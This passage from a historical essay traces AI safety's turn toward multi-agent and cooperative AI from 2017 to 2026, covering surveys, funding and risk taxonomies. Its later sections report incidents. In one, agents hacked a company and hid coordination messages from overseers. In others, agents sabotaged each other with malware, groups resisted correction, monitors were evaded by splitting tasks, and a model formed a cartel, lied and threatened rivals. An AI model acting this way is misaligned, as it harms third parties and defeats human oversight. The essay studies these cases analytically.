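But the explanation fits the other authors less well. Critch's March 2021 post told both slow and fast take-off stories and asked readers not to focus too much on the speed. He gave mostly political reasons when he predicted a "massively multipolar" future to the Future of Life Institute. He thought that people fear concentrated power, including their own, so a company that planned to take over the world would face dissent from its staff and pressure from outside. He granted that the proposal to make the first powerful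 system strong enough to prevent all others was logically valid, but called it politically and socially "crazy". He would not mind one of ten labs succeeding if all ten were working on principles that would make AI safe for everyone, but if they were all working on a safe way to take over the world, one of them might wrongly conclude that it had found it.

Expecting a slow take-off made it reasonable to study many AI systems, but not necessary. Christiano, who did more than anyone to make slow take-off respectable, went on to argue that most technical researchers should keep working on intent alignment. Clifton's agenda did not depend on whether the future would be unipolar or multipolar, since he listed that as a question to study.

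### Several older lines of work

The apparent turn may just have been several older lines of research becoming visible at the same time. Much of the evidence supports this view. Critch's theorem, the DeepMind games and surrogate goals all date from 2017, and each built on earlier work.

Some of the ideas behind the shift were decades old. In 1988, three decades before Drexler's report on AI services, he and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed building software as a market in which programs buy and sell resources. Dafoe and colleagues traced computer models of interacting agents to the 1970s and 1980s, and research on automated auctions and negotiation to the 1990s. They noted that Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying agents whose interests partly conflict as well as agents with a common goal. Critch's own list of precursors to his March 2021 post includes Charles Perrow's 1984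 book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small failures can combine into disasters that no single operator caused.

Critch also recalled in his conversation with Filan that some of the best game theorists of the Cold War, such as Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, had by their own admission failed to design a procedure for nuclear disarmament. He thought too few people had worked on the problem since. Filan asked why nobody had proved the negotiable reinforcement learning theorem before 2017, given how much economists had written about group decisions and disagreement. Critch guessed that some researchers had studied decisions that unfold over time and others had studied differences in belief, but nobody had combined the two. He later called the theorem easy, just linear algebra, and said the only special thing about it was "bothering to think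 about it".

This suggests that people's attention changed more than their knowledge did. It also makes the lack of citations between the main works less surprising. These people knew each other, and ideas could easily have spread between them without being cited, so the similar ideas in their work may not have arisen independently. ARCHES cites neither Drexler's report nor *What failure looks like*, but its acknowledgements thank Christiano for at least one conversation of three hours or more. By November 2020, Critch was also using Drexler's AI services as an example of a future in which software would need automated ways to hold other software accountable.

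Something did change in 2020, when people with a record in alignment told their own colleagues that their main problem was incomplete. Most of the earlier researchers had not been writing about extinction, and many would have been surprised to see their work included in the literature on it. Critch complained that a paper by Thomas Dietterich on making AI as robust as the best human organizations had only eight citations, and noted elsewhere that Dietterich was not a proponent of existential safety. Critch himself had been moving toward the neglected problem for a while. He released his theorem within months of co-writing an agenda about a single system and its operators, so he was apparently working on both problems before he began urging others toward the neglected one.

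Names and meetings also helped the older work look like a field. Dafoe and colleagues chose the label "cooperative AI" because terms like "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" did not make the purpose of the research clear. They described cooperative AI as a bet that certain conversations between existing fields would be productive. Critch's theorem is an example of why having a field can matter. He told Filan in December 2020 that individual researchers had approached him about it, but no whole lab had taken an interest, and that people found it hard to stay motivated when nobody around them cared about the subject. That same week, Dafoe and his co-authors held the first cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS.

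## How far the shift went: opinion, money and research from 2021 to 2026

The first cooperative AI workshop mostly drew people who already liked the idea, so a survey from a few months earlier is better evidence of what the wider field thought. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 prominent people in AI safety and governance, many of them at organizations such as CHAI, MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. In August 2020, 75 researchers (56%) answered.

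### What researchers expected in 2020

Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. They could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

| Scenario | What happens | AI systems involved |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world | One |
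| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically | Several |
| Easily measured goals | Systems pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Several |
| War | AI makes a war between humans much worse | Any number |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Any number |

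The second and third scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios".

Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed a great deal. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as they would be of a fair die's odds).

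By mid-2020, the field no longer thought mainly of one hostile superintelligence, a scenario to which respondents gave a mean probability of at most 18%. Misaligned AI was still a major concern. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, in all of which AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

Only one of the published results concerns change over time. 69% of respondents said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than in their first year in the field. This fits the idea of a shift, but people may misremember what they used to think, and they had joined the field in different years. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also pointed out that respondents might still expect a fast take-off but think that some other disaster would come first. If all 75 respondents answered this question, about 52 had lowered their estimate. If none of the 60 people who didn't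 reply had done so, the share of everyone contacted would be only 38%.

The survey also came too early to measure the influence of Critch's best-known arguments. He published his post on research areas three months later and the Production Web the following March, so respondents could not choose the latter as a scenario. Some may have counted something similar under "other scenarios", since most of the alternatives respondents described had no public write-up.

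One reader used the results to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hard version of alignment. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised against using them this way, because the scenarios overlap and better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Their definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad. They confirmed in the comments that it included a nuclear war that people could have prevented by developing aligned AI sooner, but agreed that respondents might not have read it that way.

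### The Cooperative AI Foundation

When Dafoe and his co-authors made their case in *Nature* in May 2021, they also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The prospective trustees included Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Dario Amodei, who had recently co-founded Anthropic and had been first author of the 2016 paper about one designer and one office-cleaning robot.

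The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer would develop game theory suited to AI agents. The foundation's funder added $3 million. By December 2024 the foundation listed 12 grants worth roughly $3.1 million, about a fifth of the original commitment. Most went to universities, for work such as measuring how well language models negotiate or studying how self-interested agents develop norms. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard received $233,264 to study how one AI system could serve a group, using voting rules or the product of everyone's utilities. A later list of grants includes a project by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. Dafoe and colleagues had worried in 2020 that cooperative skills would also help with coercion, and Hatz's project could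 help researchers find out when they do.

The foundation also paid for a 2023 contest at the NeurIPS conference, in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in new Melting Pot games. It drew 672 entries from 117 teams. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who received the grant for it, was first author on the 2016 paper that modeled alignment as a game between one human and one robot. The next year's contest used Concordia, a Google DeepMind program for simulating societies of language-model agents. It attracted 197 participants and 878 entries, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025). In 2024 the foundation also chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants.

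By these measures, cooperative AI had become a small academic field with a steady supply of students, but it was still a minor part of AI safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, planned to grant about $40 million within five months through a single call for technical research. That is more than twice what the Cooperative AI Foundation had received to build its field.

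More money came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on how large groups of AI agents behave (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The partners were Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation. They asked for realistic test environments, studies of how groups acquire new abilities, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and methods for monitoring whole populations of agents. Single grants can reach $1 million, so the money might pay for as few as ten projects.

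The call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, shows how far the separate lines of work had merged. It lists Drexler, Critch and Krueger, Clifton, and Dafoe and colleagues together as earlier work, although their main works of 2019 and 2020 seldom cited one another. One criterion for choosing projects is whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Critch had used much the same reasoning to justify leaving single/single alignment to the market.

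### Did multi/multi questions stay neglected?

In the comments on his March 2021 post, Critch told Christiano that researchers worried about extinction would probably neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years, or until spring 2024 to spring 2026 at the earliest. One of his reasons was that Christiano and others doubted the value of the technical work Critch wanted.

The prediction had clearly come true at the first date. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about making interactions between AI systems safe, and the analysts did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much. Their count left out general work on groups of agents, such as DeepMind's *Melting Pot 2.0* paper, and research at universities, where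 most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's money went. But the companies employed many of the people Critch had in mind.

In 2026 the prediction still looks mostly right, though less so than earlier. Google DeepMind said in its June 2026 announcement that most safety evaluations still tested models in isolation. But by then several research groups were working on the subject, and large funders were competing for their proposals.

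Some questions about single models were neglected too. In a 2022 list of open problems, Hendrycks and a co-author gave their highest neglect rating to honesty and to avoiding power-seeking, both of which can be studied in a single model. They said only a handful of people were working on avoiding power-seeking. The entire field was small, so the lack of multi-agent research is weaker evidence of anyone's priorities than it would be in a large field.

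Critch may also have misjudged why the neglect would last. He expected it to persist partly because his colleagues doubted the research. A simpler explanation is that before about 2025, few AI agents worked for long without supervision, so researchers had hardly any groups of agents to study outside games and simulations.

His 2020 scores for how neglected each area would be in 2030 have four years left to run. By "neglect" he meant how far progress in an area fell short of what he thought was needed, so nobody else can score the forecasts exactly, but some are clearly on course:

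| Research area | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 0 | Already a standard part of training chatbots |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | Companies train models to work in teams |
| Interpretability | 6 | 2 | The leading companies have their own research teams |
| Computational social choice | 5 | 4 | Researchers apply voting theory to language models, mostly outside the companies |
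| Accountability | 7 | 5 | The European Union and California have passed laws on the most powerful models |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 7 | MIRI, once the main center, has turned to policy and communication |

The forecast for agent foundations may even have been too optimistic, since Critch credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress in that area. The entry on accountability is only indirect support, because it is about law and Critch was scoring technical research.

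Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the most uncomfortable success. Critch doubted that the field would become more civic-minded as it grew. Companies now train models to delegate work to copies of themselves and to take orders from those copies. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reports that OpenAI believes such training helped cause a serious incident by teaching agents to defer to one another.

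### New maps of the risks

Critch had also expected research on side effects to remain neglected, because courts find it easier to punish harm that has one responsible party. In June 2023 he and Stuart Russell made responsibility the basis of "TASRA", a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. This gave them six types of risk:

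1. Responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody in particular is to blame.
2. The effects of an AI system are bigger than its developers expected.
3. The effects are worse than they expected.
4. The developers know about the harm and accept it for their own benefit.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
6. States use AI as a weapon.

The Production Web is one of the taxonomy's stories for its first type. The taxonomy resembles the list of deployment disasters in ARCHES but also covers harms short of extinction, which makes it more useful to people who regulate ordinary companies. It helps them least with the Production Web, because knowing that no one in particular is to blame does not tell them whom to stop.

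The Cooperative AI Foundation published a much more detailed map in February 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues described three ways for groups of agents to fail. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate (*miscoordination*). Agents that want different things may fail to cooperate (*conflict*). Or agents may cooperate when people don't want them to (*collusion*). Hammond and colleagues also identified seven risk factors that can lie behind these failures:

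- *Information asymmetries*: some agents know things that others don't, as when a negotiator hides its real limit.
- *Network effects*: a small change or error spreads through connected agents.
- *Selection pressures*: training or competition favors agents with harmful habits.
- *Destabilizing dynamics*: agents react to one another in a loop, as the trading programs did in the flash crash.
- *Commitment problems*: agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
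- *Emergent agency*: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- *Multi-agent security*: attackers exploit the connections between agents.

Much of this was familiar from 2019 and 2020, when Clifton wrote about commitment and Drexler warned that connected services might start to act like an agent. The main novelty was putting these concerns side by side, with examples from experiments and existing systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) said that safety research had to extend beyond single systems. "Gradual Disempowerment", another of the fullest statements of the newer view, had come out a month earlier.

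In "Distributional AGI Safety", released in December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers led by Nenad Tomašev argued that human-level general intelligence might first emerge from a network of more limited agents. One agent might find documents, another analyze the figures and a third write software, so that together they could do work none of them could do alone. The researchers called this a "patchwork AGI" and proposed having such agents trade inside controlled markets, with reputations, audits and human oversight.

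Drexler had described a similar network as a reason for hope, since no single part of it needed broad goals. Tomašev and colleagues thought the network itself might need controlling. They also wrote that safety research had focused mainly on individual systems and paid much less attention to this possibility. Their paper came from one of the leading AI companies, so it is good evidence that the newer view had reached the mainstream and that most research had not yet followed it.

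By 2026 governments were also taking an interest. The second International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, said that interactions between agents add to the risks each agent poses. In August the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study it had commissioned. The study distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organization controls every agent. In the second, several organizations use their agents in a shared environment and accept common rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority.

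The first setting is close to what Critch and Krueger called single/multi delegation, and the other two are forms of multi/multi delegation. Reid and colleagues also ask who can act when something goes wrong. A company can shut down all of its own agents, but it can only ask another company to shut down its agents. On the open internet, it may not know whom to ask. The following month, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) called existing governance and risk management frameworks ill-equipped for such risks.

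### The incidents of 2026

A real case of AI agents acting together came in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Anderson, the agents left one another messages through file names on a compromised server, shared methods of attack and began to call themselves a swarm. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared this message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

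This is weaker support than it looks for the view that safe individuals do not guarantee a safe group, because the individual agents were not very safe to begin with. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. The agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on their test. Christiano could reasonably say that aligning each model better would have prevented the whole affair. Critch could reply that the agents made one another behave worse and become more capable, which nobody would have learned by testing them separately.

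All of the agents also worked for one company, so this was a single/multi failure. Clifton and Dafoe worried about bargaining failures between rival principals, but so far these have appeared mostly in experiments. That may simply be because most groups of agents still work for a single principal, as the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its funding call.

The incident also bears on an earlier argument for having many AI systems. Hendrycks and a co-author suggested in 2022 that if power were spread among several agents, they would be less likely to fail together. That works only if the agents differ, so Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family. If two models each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of them, but if the second is a copy that makes the same mistakes, both will still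 miss 5%.

Researchers have begun to study these effects under more controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company gave several agents access to the same software project but slightly different instructions, such as translating the code into different programming languages. None of the agents had a harmful assignment, but they often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. In another experiment, a coordinated group found about as many security flaws as independent agents did with the same amount of computation, so working together does not always make agents more capable.

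Other recent results are also mixed. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. But Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the danger easy to reduce for now. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain what will happen at larger scales.

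### What companies tell their models and what they test

AI companies had to deal with several principals as soon as they started selling chatbots, and they did it mainly by ranking them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has ranked OpenAI's own rules first since its first version in 2024, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the models, and then those of users. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy it, then users, though the order is not strict. Businesses may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

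The shared robot in Critch's theorem weighs its principals' wishes instead of ranking its principals. A ranking is much easier to apply. It also gives people less reason to exaggerate what they want, because the higher-ranked instruction takes priority however strongly the other party feels. But it works because the company that trains the model decides who comes first. Rival governments that wanted to share a system would have to agree on the order themselves.

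Anthropic's constitution also has a few passages on other agents. Claude should treat their instructions as information unless they are acting as its principals. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing the other side's interests. It should refuse to go along if the agents around it, including its own copies, drift toward something harmful. These are sensible rules for multi/multi delegation, but they don't define a fair deal between Claude's principal and the principal of another company's model.

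Companies have done less to test such behavior. They usually publish a *system card*, a report on abilities and safety tests, when they release an important model. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between simulated vending machine businesses in which an earlier Claude model had organized a cartel. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing that its subject is neglected. But the companies could easily refute a false claim about what their system cards contain, and Google DeepMind's description of safety testing matches Anderson's finding.

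The vending machine contest revealed a problem that a test with one model, one user and no rivals might well have missed. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten its rivals and refuse refunds in the simulated market. Anthropic blamed this training, together with some training on business tasks. According to Anderson, the behavior disappeared when the company left both kinds of training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

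Most alignment research still studies one model at a time, partly for good reasons. Tests on a single model are cheaper and easier to interpret, and a model that deceives its own user is unlikely to be trustworthy in a group. Testing a group also requires choosing its members, and 20 models can form 190 pairs of different models and 4,845 groups of four, before anyone varies the instructions or the number of copies. A company can't test them all, and it can't test its models against a rival's unreleased ones unless the rival agrees.
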